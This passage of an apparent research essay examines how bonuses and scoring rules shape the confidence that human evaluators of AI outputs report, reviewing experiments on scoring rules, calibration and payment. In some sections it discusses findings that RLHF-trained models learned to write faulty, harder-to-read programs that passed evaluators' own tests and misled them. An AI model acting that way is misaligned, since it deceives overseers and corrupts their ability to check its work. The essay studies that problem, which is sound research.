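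Are many people risk-averse enough to choose 75%? In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) asked students and business-school staff at three American universities to make ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each lottery's higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The later a person switched to the riskier lottery, the more risk-averse they were.

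About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants were risk-averse, but only about 4% made choices that implied a risk-aversion coefficient above 0.97. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payments by 20 and paid them in cash, that share rose to 17%. The $1 to $9 at stake on a single program is closer to the smaller payments. If the programming students resembled these participants, at most one or two of the ten would have chosen 75% out of risk aversion, mainly on programs where they were close to guessing.

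Even these shares may be too high. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) argues that the method makes people look more risk-averse than they are, because researchers have to assume a particular form of utility function to interpret the choices.

The threshold of 1.1 also depends on the student ignoring the rest of her money. If she adds the payment to $10 she has already earned, 75% is the better choice on a coin flip only when γ is above about 4.7. Claiming certainty is also safer when she judges many programs. If she guesses on 20 programs and marks them all 100%, she earns $100 on average, compared with $60 if she marks them all 75%. Marking 75% would earn her more only if she got three or fewer right, which happens about once in 800 times if the guesses are independent.

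### What the students did

If the students had all maximised their average pay, they would never have labelled a program 75%. Yet in Wen and colleagues' preliminary results, the additional wrong programs that students accepted after RLHF were mostly marked 75%, while the reading evaluators accepted more wrong arguments at 100%.

From the payments alone, we would expect nearly the reverse, because only the programming students had a financial reason to claim certainty. But the tasks, people and time limits also differed, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the payments had no effect. The programming students might have chosen 75% even more often under a different bonus.

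Another result suggests that the students were not simply claiming certainty. When Wen and colleagues trained a model directly on whether its programs passed every test, the students judging its output became more confident and better calibrated. Their confidence could not have risen if they had marked everything 100% from the start.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training explain much of the apparent effect of RLHF. This does not explain why students chose a label that usually paid them less.

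### Possible reasons for the 75% labels

Wen and colleagues conjecture that the students hesitated because they knew the problems were hard, and the way the students worked supports this. They relied heavily on their own tests, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones per program. Faulty programs from the model before RLHF typically failed the student's first test, and a single failure can prove that a program is faulty. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests. A student who saw every test pass had some evidence that the program was correct, but so few tests couldn't prove it, and she had good reason to suspect that she had missed something.

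The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job each) and more complicated branching, so students had to rely more on tests and less on following the logic. "Correct, 75%" seems a natural answer from someone who has seen a program pass a few tests but doesn't fully understand it. But one evaluator judged a faulty program 100% correct after it passed four of the evaluator's own tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem.

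This conjecture explains why a student might have been 75% sure. But at 75% sure, she would have earned twice as much on average by marking 100% as by marking 75%, so something else must have kept her from claiming certainty.

She may have answered the confidence question honestly, even if that meant earning less. People often follow instructions without looking for the most profitable answer, and a student who regarded the work as research may have thought it wrong to claim a certainty she didn't have. She may also have worried about how a confident mistake would look. She had passed a training phase in which Wen and colleagues dropped half of the students, and she might have preferred being wrong at 75% confidence to being wrong at 100%, even though the main bonus barely distinguished between the two.

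Another possibility is that students didn't work out the payments. Comparing 1 + 8q with 2 + 2q is easy, but few people do it while checking code under a ten-minute limit. The screenshot of the programming interface shows the five options without the payments beside them. A student who remembered only that confident answers paid more if right and less if wrong might easily have assumed that she should save 100% for cases where she was certain, as she should under a sensible bonus.

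Experiments support this explanation to some extent. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, asked 48 Princeton students to forecast other people's moves in a simple two-player game. One group's pay followed the linear rule, under which anyone who leans even slightly towards one outcome should give it the highest probability allowed. The experimenters limited all forecasts to between 10% and 90%. Only 33.2% of forecasts in this group were at either limit, compared with 19.6% under the quadratic rule and 2.5% under the logarithmic rule. The linear rule did produce more extreme forecasts, but most of the forecasts were not the ones that theory recommends. About 30% were exactly 50/50 under each of the three rules. (Under the linear rule, someone who really considers both outcomes equally likely loses nothing by saying so.)

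People may learn to exploit such a rule with practice. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) selected people who appeared risk-neutral over the sums involved and paid them for forecasts under an improper rule. Participants could miss the best-paying strategy in the early rounds, but over many rounds their behaviour fitted the theory. Since risk aversion couldn't explain the early misses, inexperience is the more likely cause. The programming students had judged ten programs in the training phase. Whether further practice taught them to claim certainty would depend on whether they saw how much each label earned them.

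Risk aversion may explain some of the pattern, but probably only a small part. A student 75% sure would have needed a risk-aversion coefficient of nearly 2 to prefer the 75% option, and Holt and Laury found coefficients above 1.37 in only about 1% of people at low stakes and 6% at the higher ones. Risk aversion could have mattered more for students who were barely leaning towards "correct".

The published data can't separate these explanations, and several could be true of the same student. With only ten students, one or two who favored the 75% button could also have strongly affected the totals. What a 75% label means depends on the explanation. An honest student marks 75% when her belief is close to 75%, while a student with a coefficient of 2 who follows her financial interest marks it at any belief from 50% to 78%. Many of the second student's 75% labels may therefore be little better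 than guesses.

Researchers could learn more by varying the bonus. For example, they could pay the same students $9 for each right judgment and $1 for each wrong one on some programs, regardless of reported confidence, so that choosing 75% no longer cost anything. If 75% labels became much more common, the original bonus had probably been discouraging them. Lottery choices like Holt and Laury's would show which students were risk-averse, and a short quiz on expected payments would show who understood the scheme.

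### Discouraging "unsure" can change the approval rate

The bonus may have affected more than the confidence labels. Wen and colleagues converted each answer into a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% that the model's output was correct. They counted an evaluator as agreeing with the model only if her confidence was above 50%, and otherwise as disagreeing. An evaluator who chose "unsure" therefore counted as disagreeing, even though she had expressed no opinion.

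A bonus that pushes hesitant evaluators to choose "correct" or "wrong" can therefore raise the approval rate, even if they find the outputs no more convincing. Here is an invented example with 100 faulty and 100 correct programs. In the first row, evaluators use "unsure" freely. In the second, the bonus stops them from using it, and their doubtful cases split evenly between "correct" and "wrong".

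| Bonus | Faulty programs: accepted / unsure / rejected | Correct programs: accepted / unsure / rejected | False positive rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" is acceptable | 30 / 20 / 50 | 60 / 20 / 20 | 30% | 35% |
| "Unsure" is discouraged | 40 / 0 / 60 | 70 / 0 / 30 | 40% | 35% |

The false positive rate rises by ten percentage points, even though no evaluator has changed her mind about any program. Before the change, an "unsure" counted as a correct rejection if the program was faulty and as a mistake if it was correct. When evaluators have to choose, half of the "unsure" answers become "correct" for both kinds of program, and the two effects cancel out in the overall error rate. If unsure evaluators lean towards "correct", perhaps because the program has passed their few tests, the false positive rate rises further.

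The payments also differed from the scoring when a student chose "unsure". She earned $2 whether the program was faulty or correct, but Wen and colleagues scored her as right if it was faulty and wrong if it was correct.

Some evaluators on the reading task did choose "unsure". In an additional experiment on 160 of the 250 questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for picking the correct answer, not for arguing convincingly. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often responded with "I'm not sure". Counting these responses as disapproval would have lowered both the approval rate and the false positive rate, so some of the evaluators' apparent rejections of wrong answers may have been indecision. Programming students with the same doubts had a financial reason to choose a side, so their indecision was more likely to be recorded as approval.

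## Do bonuses change the confidence people state?

A payment table shows how much an evaluator could gain by overstating her confidence. To find out whether she will overstate it, researchers can pay people in different ways, preferably assigned at random, and compare the confidence they report.

A bonus can affect how often people are right, how confident they say they are on average, and how closely their confidence follows their accuracy. If a bonus raises both accuracy and average confidence by ten percentage points, people have probably worked harder and noticed that they know more. If it raises only their confidence, they have become more overconfident, or less underconfident.

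In the experiments below, money often changed people's confidence by several percentage points but rarely made them more accurate. Most of these experiments come from psychology and economics, and their participants compared patterns, memorised words or guessed the colour of an urn. Two experiments varied the pay of people who judged AI outputs, but in both, pay did not depend on stated confidence.

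### Possible gains and possible losses

Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, showed people two striped patterns for a fraction of a second and asked which had the higher contrast. Participants learned the stake only after choosing, so it could affect their confidence but not their choice. They then stated their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%. Some trials offered a chance to win €1, some carried a risk of losing €1, and some had no money at stake. The payment was a lottery like the one Sun and colleagues used, so honest reports gave participants the best chance of a good result.

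In the first experiment, the 24 participants stated confidence about 4 percentage points higher when they could win €1 than when they could lose €1, but their accuracy was the same. With nothing at stake they were about 11 points overconfident, so possible gains made their calibration worse and possible losses made it better.

Discrimination, by contrast, improved whenever money was at stake, whether participants could win or lose it. When they were paid for accurate confidence, they apparently attended more closely to the evidence for their choice, but they also shifted all their reports up or down.

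Participants might have misunderstood the lottery and thought that high confidence would win them more money. To check this, Lebreton and colleagues had 21 new people do the task in two versions. One used the lottery, and the other paid only for correct choices, so stated confidence didn't affect earnings. The difference in stated confidence between possible gains and possible losses was about 5 points with the lottery and about 4 points without it, and a misunderstanding of the lottery can't explain the difference in the version without one. Discrimination improved only with the lottery, which paid for accurate confidence.

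Two further experiments varied the size of the stakes. The first tested 35 people with stakes of 10 cents and €1, and the second tested 24 people and added a €2 stake. Larger possible gains raised confidence and larger possible losses lowered it. In the second experiment, raising the possible gain from 10 cents to €2 increased stated confidence by about 1.5 points, while raising the possible loss by the same amount lowered it by about 2.3 points. Discrimination was no better with large stakes than with small ones.

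Lebreton and colleagues suggest that people treat their mood as information. The prospect of winning feels good, and people mistake some of that feeling for confidence in their answer. Possible losses lowered confidence, which is evidence against the competing idea that people believe whatever would benefit them. Being right also benefits someone who would otherwise lose €1, so that idea predicts that possible losses should raise confidence too.

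The shift persisted partly because it reduced people's chance of winning only slightly. Lebreton and colleagues estimate that a well-calibrated person whose stated confidence rose as much as their participants' did would be about 0.1 percentage points less likely to win. The loss grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, so it is larger for someone who is already overconfident. Someone who started 11 points too high would lose about 2 percentage points in total.

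Possible losses may have improved calibration only because these participants were overconfident to begin with. If losses lower everyone's confidence, they would make an underconfident evaluator's calibration worse. Lebreton and colleagues say their data can't settle this, so it is too early to conclude that employers should threaten evaluators with losses.

The stakes also changed between trials, which may have made them more noticeable than a bonus that stays the same for weeks. If the effect carries over, it probably raised the confidence of the students in Wen and colleagues' programming task, since every payment in their table was a gain. On a five-step scale, a rise of a few points would rarely move someone to the next label unless they were already near the border.

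The bias may also depend on whether people are judging their own decisions. In four experiments with similar visual tasks, *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* compares people's confidence in their own decisions with their beliefs about things they had not decided. Incentives biased both, but biased confidence in their own decisions substantially more. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024) report a similar difference in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*. When an evaluator marks a program "correct" and then says how sure she is, she is judging her own decision. Asking her only for the probability that the program works might therefore reduce the bias, although nobody can tell from visual tasks by how much.

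### Paying people to predict their own memory

Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, found larger increases in confidence. They showed students 60 words and asked after each one how likely they were to remember it later. Everyone earned money for the words they recalled. A randomly chosen half could also win or lose up to 5 cents per prediction. A prediction of 100% earned 5 cents if the participant later recalled the word and cost 5 cents if she didn't. These payments were reversed for a prediction of 0%. A prediction of 50% earned nothing, and the payments for other predictions lay in between.

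| Result | Experiment 1, predictions unpaid | Experiment 1, predictions paid | Experiment 2, predictions unpaid | Experiment 2, predictions paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of recall | 38% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | about 0 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Discrimination (gamma) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Gamma is a correlation that equals 1 if every recalled word had a higher prediction than every forgotten one, and 0 if predictions and recall are unrelated. The first experiment had 128 participants and the second 129. Payment for predictions made no detectable difference to recall, which was between 36% and 44% in all four groups. It therefore turned well-calibrated averages into overconfident ones. The improvement in discrimination was statistically significant only in the first experiment. (In the second experiment, the difference in average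 predictions was also no longer significant in a more detailed analysis that took account of the features of each word.)

This payment is a form of the linear rule, which rewards extreme reports, but exaggerating to earn more would not explain why the average rose. Suppose a participant gives herself a 40% chance of remembering a word. On average, she would earn 1 cent by predicting 0% and 0.2 cents by predicting 40%, and she would lose 1 cent by predicting 100%. Participants forgot more than half of the words, so they would often have earned the most by predicting 0%. Optimism seems a better explanation than strategy, and Bröder and colleagues also point to mood.

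The second experiment also tested whether money makes people rely on better evidence. People tend to expect to remember words better when they are in large print, although print size has little or no effect on memory. Print size misled the paid participants about as much as the unpaid ones. Evaluators of AI outputs may similarly take polished wording as a sign of correctness, and a bonus for accurate confidence may not prevent this.

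Most of the earlier experiments that Bröder and colleagues review also found that rewards increase overconfidence. In one, people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right number. Paying them for accuracy made the ranges narrower, so fewer contained the right number. In another, payment raised the overconfidence of American students answering trivia questions but not that of Taiwanese students, who were more overconfident to start with. Two studies of real exams found that incentives reduced overconfidence, but this was because the students' results improved, not because their estimates became more modest.

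It is less certain whether paying for confidence improves discrimination. The evidence that it does comes from two small experiments by Lebreton and colleagues with the lottery payment, and from one of Bröder and colleagues' two experiments with a different payment rule. Bröder and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment, *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, as a failure to replicate Lebreton and colleagues' result. But that experiment paid participants for correct choices, and Lebreton and colleagues had also found no improvement under that kind of payment.

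### Explaining a proper rule can make reports less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people reported their beliefs less honestly when they understood the payments better, though we might expect the opposite under a strictly proper rule. They tested Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances to win a prize and should therefore work even for risk-averse people.

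The researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a computer would choose a red or a blue urn, and gave them the probability of red, such as 8 in 10. The students then had to state the chance that the urn was red, for a prize of $8. The honest answer was the probability they had just read, so any other answer was a false report.

All the students heard that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 heard nothing more about the payments. A second group of about the same size also saw, for each report they considered, their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. A third group saw the same information and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one.

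| What the students knew about the payments | False reports overall | When the true chance was 50% | When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| The chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

The students who knew the chances of winning made nearly twice as many false reports as those who didn't. Most of the additional false reports erred towards 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, these students gave a false report in that direction in 28.3% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the students without the details. False reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average, so they were not just slips of the mouse.

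The numbers on the screen help explain this. A student who honestly stated 80% for red had a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue. If she stated 70%, these became 91% and 51%. Her overall chance fell from 84% to 83%, because red was four times as likely as blue, but giving up 5 points to gain 15 can look like a good deal. Stating 50% gave her a 75% chance whatever the colour, and some students said afterwards that they had done this deliberately.

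Danz and colleagues found that students' attitudes to risk did not predict who made false reports or who moved towards 50%, so risk aversion was not the cause. The calculator helped somewhat, presumably because it showed that honesty gave the best overall chance. But students who had it still gave more false reports than those who knew nothing about the numbers.

A fourth group of 60 students began without the details but saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned them. In the first two rounds, 21.7% of their reports were false, the same share as among students who never saw the details. By the last two rounds, the share had risen to 34.2%. If evaluators can work out the payment table from their earnings, leaving it out of the instructions may only delay false reports.

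Details of the payments also drew students towards 50% on a harder question, where they did not know the true probability. Real evaluators rarely know it either. Danz and colleagues showed the students balls drawn from the chosen urn and asked for updated reports. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, students who had the details reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, against 2.9% for those without them.

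Telling participants the payment details could change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people add up numbers, choose whether to compete for a prize and estimate how they rank against others. When participants weren't told the details, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, and this helped to explain why more men chose to compete. When participants were told the details, the difference in reported confidence disappeared.

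Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data from the urn experiments and confirmed the bias towards 50%. Their reanalysis makes a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but it involved no new participants, so it doesn't show that the result would recur elsewhere. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, later reviewed many other experiments on whether payment rules that should work in theory also work in practice.

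A more recent experiment was run online, a setting closer to most paid evaluation. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared two payment methods with simply asking people for their beliefs. People made larger errors under the binarized scoring rule than with no payment. A second lottery method, similar to Sun and colleagues', also reduced accuracy, though by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. People with better probabilistic reasoning made smaller errors under the second method, but not under the binarized rule.

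Danz and colleagues cite several older experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and paid reports did better than unpaid ones. These results don't necessarily conflict with the newer ones, because a proper rule can be better than an improper rule and still lead some people to report something other than what they believe. Paying for reports may also help most where people would otherwise answer carelessly, and few people need a bonus to repeat a probability they have just read.

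Lebreton and colleagues changed the amount at stake while keeping the payment rule the same, and found that possible gains raised confidence. Danz and colleagues kept the prize at $8 and changed what people knew about the rule, and found that payment details pulled confidence towards 50%. These seemingly conflicting results may be compatible, because a bonus could make an evaluator feel more certain and also tempt her to hedge. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the payments, how prominently the employer displays them and how sure she was to begin with.

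Under an improper rule such as Wen and colleagues' programming bonus, evaluators may report more honestly if the payment table is hidden, because they can't calculate that exaggerating their confidence would earn them more.

Withholding the details of the payment rule was easy in the laboratory. Danz and colleagues offered to explain the exact rule at the end, and only one of the 60 students who had not seen the details asked. Freelancers who earn much of their income from bonuses would have more reason to ask.

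Researchers can also correct for misreporting by having people report known probabilities, as Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues did. If someone states 70% whenever the true chance is 80%, researchers can read her later reports of 70% as 80%. The correction assumes that she misreports her own beliefs in the same way as she misreports known probabilities.

### Bonuses for people who judge AI answers

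One argument for bonuses is that they make evaluators more accurate, regardless of their effect on confidence. The general evidence for this is mixed. Bröder and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 studies and concluded that incentives help only when they increase effort and effort improves results. In a more recent experiment in Kenya, some participants could earn roughly a month's income by avoiding common reasoning errors. They spent longer on the problems but were only marginally more accurate.

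Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers fit this pattern. An accuracy bonus made little difference to those who worked without AI help, who were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Judging by the reported standard error, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8.

The researchers also offered the bonus to two groups who had an AI assistant. Among people who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, 72.4% of ratings were right with the bonus and 73.3% without it. The other group also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, and the bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy either. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the one without AI help, because the assisted groups with a bonus did the work a week after those without one.

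Jain and colleagues tried a bonus because earlier research had found that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have more money at stake. In their experiment, however, people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did much worse than unassisted people on sentences the assistant had got wrong, even when both groups could earn the bonus. Money may not help people who find a mistaken explanation convincing, because they have no sign that they need to look further.

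A second experiment with AI answers did record confidence as a probability. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people through Prolific. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct, then asked an AI model, GPT-3.5, about the question and stated their probabilities again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

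Recchia and colleagues told a random half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, on top of the £18.16 that everyone received. They found no significant effect on accuracy, the probability participants gave to the correct answer, or calibration.

But this bonus did not depend on the confidence people stated, and it depended on their accuracy at most indirectly. Recchia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of each participant's conversation and told it to imitate the participant's way of questioning. They then tested it on 72 similar questions, where its normal accuracy was 75%. The participant earned the bonus if GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by at least ten percentage points. The £6 therefore gave participants a reason to ask good questions, but no reason to state 60% confidence rather than 99%.

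The bonus was also hard to earn. Nobody earned it, although one participant's transcript raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%, just short of the target. Participants couldn't check during the task whether their questions were working. The lack of an effect is therefore only weak evidence about bonuses for accuracy, and even weaker evidence about bonuses for confidence.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork in two waves to research 48 questions each. The first wave received $17.50 per question. The second received the same amount plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Within each wave, a randomly chosen half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

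| Group | Accuracy in wave 1, without the bonus | Accuracy in wave 2, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No research suggestions | 74% | 74% |
| Research suggestions | 72% | 75% |

A bonus of $15 per correct answer is a strong incentive next to $17.50 in basic pay, yet accuracy hardly differed between the waves. This comparison can't isolate the bonus's effect, because Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to the waves at random and changed the instructions as well as the pay. For example, they asked only the first wave to keep checking the AI's claims for the rest of a 20-minute period even after reaching a conclusion. Extra motivation from the bonus could have made up for less required checking, or neither change may have mattered.

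### Prizes for the top scorer

Some employers pay a bonus only to the evaluators with the best scores, which keeps the total cost fixed. This can reward evaluators for exaggerating their confidence, even if a proper scoring rule determines the scores, because they have to beat their rivals to win the bonus and a good average score may not be enough.

Suppose two evaluators judge the same program, and the one with the higher quadratic score wins $10. One of them is 70% sure that the program is correct. She expects her rival to call it correct too, with a stated confidence equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. She also assumes that her rival's confidence is unrelated to whether the program is correct.

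If the program is correct, the higher stated confidence wins. If it is faulty, the lower one wins. With a stated confidence of r, she is above her rival with probability 2r − 1 and below with probability 2 − 2r. Her chance of winning is therefore

0.7 × (2r − 1) + 0.3 × (2 − 2r) = 0.8r − 0.1.

This rises steadily with r. She has a 46% chance of the prize if she honestly states 70% and a 70% chance if she claims to be certain, so exaggerating raises her expected prize from $4.60 to $7.00. If the employer paid her the quadratic score directly, the same exaggeration would lower her average pay. The quadratic score is strictly proper, but the contest makes it work something like the linear rule.

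More rivals make honesty even less attractive in this example. With nine rivals like the first, stating 70% wins only about 0.3% of the time, because all nine must state probabilities on the same side of hers. Claiming certainty still wins 70% of the time. If the rivals all reason this way, everyone claims certainty and the scores no longer show who had good reason to be confident.

A prize for the top score gives evaluators less reason to exaggerate their confidence when it depends on many judgements. Suppose ten evaluators each judge 20 programs, with an independent 70% chance of being right on each, and nine always state 70% confidence. The tenth has a 10% chance of the top score if she does the same, but only about 7% if she claims certainty every time, because she then needs an unusually lucky run to make up for the heavy penalties on her errors. The best strategy depends on the number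 of judgements and on what the others do, so an employer can't assume that the winners' stated confidence is honest.

One experiment with such a prize had a more encouraging result. Bröder and colleagues describe a study by Hasselhorn and colleagues in which 80 people predicted how many words they would recall from lists of 32. Half of them knew that the six most accurate predictors would receive extra money. Both groups underestimated their recall, by 15% in the prize group and 22% in the other. However, they were predicting a number of words, so they had no probabilities to exaggerate. They could also have made their predictions more accurate by deliberately recalling fewer words than they were able to.

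### The comparison that would settle the question

None of the experiments with AI outputs described so far varied a bonus for stated confidence. Wen and colleagues paid for confidence but gave all their programming students the same payment table, and Sun and colleagues used one lottery rule for all their participants. To learn how such a bonus affects evaluators, researchers would have to randomly assign different bonuses to people who judge the same AI outputs.

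A useful experiment would pay at least one group a fixed bonus per correct judgement, one a proper confidence bonus and one according to a table like Wen and colleagues'. The first group would show what people report when confidence doesn't affect their pay. The average bonus should be about the same in each group, since Lebreton and colleagues' results suggest that the amount at stake can shift confidence by itself. Researchers would also need to decide whether to show evaluators the payments, or they could split each group and test both.

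Such an experiment would need more people than many evaluation studies have. In Bröder and colleagues' experiments, participants' average predictions typically had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If evaluators' average confidence varies as much, researchers would need roughly 125 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. With ten people in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

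A study could use fewer people by having each evaluator work under several bonuses in random order, which removes lasting differences between people from the comparison. This design let Lebreton and colleagues detect shifts of about 4 points with only 24 participants. The drawback is that evaluators who have learned to claim certainty under one bonus may keep doing so under the next, even when it no longer pays.

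Jain and colleagues collected confidence ratings but didn't analyse them. Comparing the ratings of the unassisted groups with and without the accuracy bonus would show whether the prospect of a reward made people more confident even though their overall accuracy hardly changed.

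## Why is a stated 75% not a 75% chance of being right?

Judgements marked 75% will agree with the gold labels three times in four only if evaluators hold accurate beliefs and report them faithfully. A bonus mainly affects the reporting. It may persuade evaluators to state what they believe, but those beliefs may still be inaccurate.

### From belief to label

An evaluator's *reporting function* is the rule she uses to turn a belief into a stated confidence. She may not be aware of it. Payment, her habits and the scale on the screen all shape it.

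Payment can make evaluators report more confidence than they have. Under Wen and colleagues' programming bonus, a student trying to maximize her bonus would have marked everything 100%. If she was right 69% of the time, as the students were on outputs from before RLHF, her labels would have been overconfident by 31 percentage points, even if she privately judged her own chances correctly.

A short scale distorts reported confidence even if everyone is honest. For example, an evaluator might have to choose between 50%, 75% and 100%, and always pick the label nearest to her belief. In this example, her beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

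| Label | Beliefs it covers | Share of judgements that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% to 62.5% | 56% |
| 75% | 62.5% to 87.5% | 75% |
| 100% | 87.5% to 100% | 94% |

Rounding alone makes her look underconfident at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top. The 75% label is accurate here only because her beliefs are spread evenly. If the programs were so hard that most of her beliefs lay just above 62.5%, fewer than 70% of the judgements she marked 75% might be right.

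Evaluators are also inconsistent. The same person might be 80% sure about a program in the morning and 90% sure in the afternoon, on the same evidence. Because nobody can report more than 100%, the judgements at the top of the scale include many that this inconsistency pushes up from lower down, so they are right less often than stated. Near 50% the opposite happens, and judgements are right more often than stated.

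### From evidence to belief

People are usually more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones, where they are often underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) review research on this *hard-easy effect* in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They think the simplest explanation is statistical: difficulty changes people's accuracy more directly than it changes their confidence.

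Suppose an evaluator judges 90% of easy programs and 60% of hard ones correctly, and sees equally many of each. If she senses only half the difference in difficulty, she states 82.5% confidence on the easy programs and 67.5% on the hard ones. Her average stated confidence of 75% matches her overall accuracy, but she is underconfident by 7.5 points on the easy programs and overconfident by the same amount on the hard ones. Clients mostly hire evaluators to judge outputs that are hard to check, so this effect alone would make overconfidence common in the evaluators' work.

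Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found a similar pattern in eleven language models. In the hardest version of a test about life expectancy, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. This fits the statistical explanation, since the models had no bonus or reputation at stake, although they may also have learned the pattern from human writing.

Text that sounds convincing can also make evaluators of AI outputs too confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that longer explanations made participants more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Participants earned a flat rate of about $12 an hour, so this bias can occur without a bonus.

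A second experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how much an AI model's answer can change people's confidence while the payment stays the same. Participants answered questions under the lottery rule described earlier. Some then saw a language model's answer to each question, others saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. All participants could then revise their answers and confidence.

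| What participants saw | Right, before and after | Average stated confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

The models' answers made people more accurate, but raised their confidence by considerably more. Seeing the models' confidence made people even more overconfident, probably because the models were heavily overconfident.

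### Checking confidence against gold labels

To find out what a label is worth, researchers compare it with gold labels. Here is an invented evaluator who made 200 judgements.

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points too low |
| 75% | 80 | 52 | 65% | 10 points too high |
| 100% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 15 points too high |

A *calibration curve* plots the share right against the stated confidence. Perfect calibration is a diagonal line, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the curve into one number by averaging the sizes of the gaps, weighted by the number of judgements in each group:

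ECE = (40 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.10 + 80 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.11.

When evaluators state their confidence on a continuous scale, researchers usually group the judgements into bins first, such as 80% to 90%. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so they often also report overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy. This evaluator states 80% on average and is right 71% of the time, so she is overconfident by 9 points.

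Her Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, is 0.205 (lower is better). If she had stated her average accuracy of 71% every time, she would have scored 0.206, so her confidence ratings, taken literally, are hardly more useful than that average.

She would also have had a perfect ECE of 0 if she had stated 71% every time, even though that would have been as uninformative as Ben's constant 70% in the earlier example. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and treats the ECE as secondary.

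The ECE is also unreliable in small samples, because chance gaps between stated confidence and accuracy increase it whether they are positive or negative. A perfectly calibrated evaluator who made 100 judgements, spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. With 400 judgements, it would still be about 0.035. Small samples also make the accuracy of a single label uncertain. In the table above, 65% of the 80 judgements marked 75% were right, but the long-run share could plausibly be from 54% to 75%.

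### A proper rule does not guarantee calibration

Under the quadratic rule, an evaluator who believes she has a 90% chance of being right expects to earn the most by stating 90%. If she is really right 70% of the time, she would earn more on average by stating 70%, but she doesn't know that. She might learn it from feedback, if she gets enough.

Judges with a proper scoring rule and regular feedback were still miscalibrated in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). They answered two-option questions about short stories they couldn't read. In a debate, two experts who could read the story argued for opposite answers and showed the judge short quotations. In a consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The experts were either people or the language model GPT-4. After each round, the judge stated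 a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. By the time she states her final probability, she can no longer change t, so the penalty for extra rounds doesn't affect which probability is best. The rest is the logarithmic rule. The screen showed judges what they would score if either answer turned out to be correct, and they learned the correct answer after each session. But the score affected only their place on a leaderboard. Their pay was hourly.

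| Condition | Judgements | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
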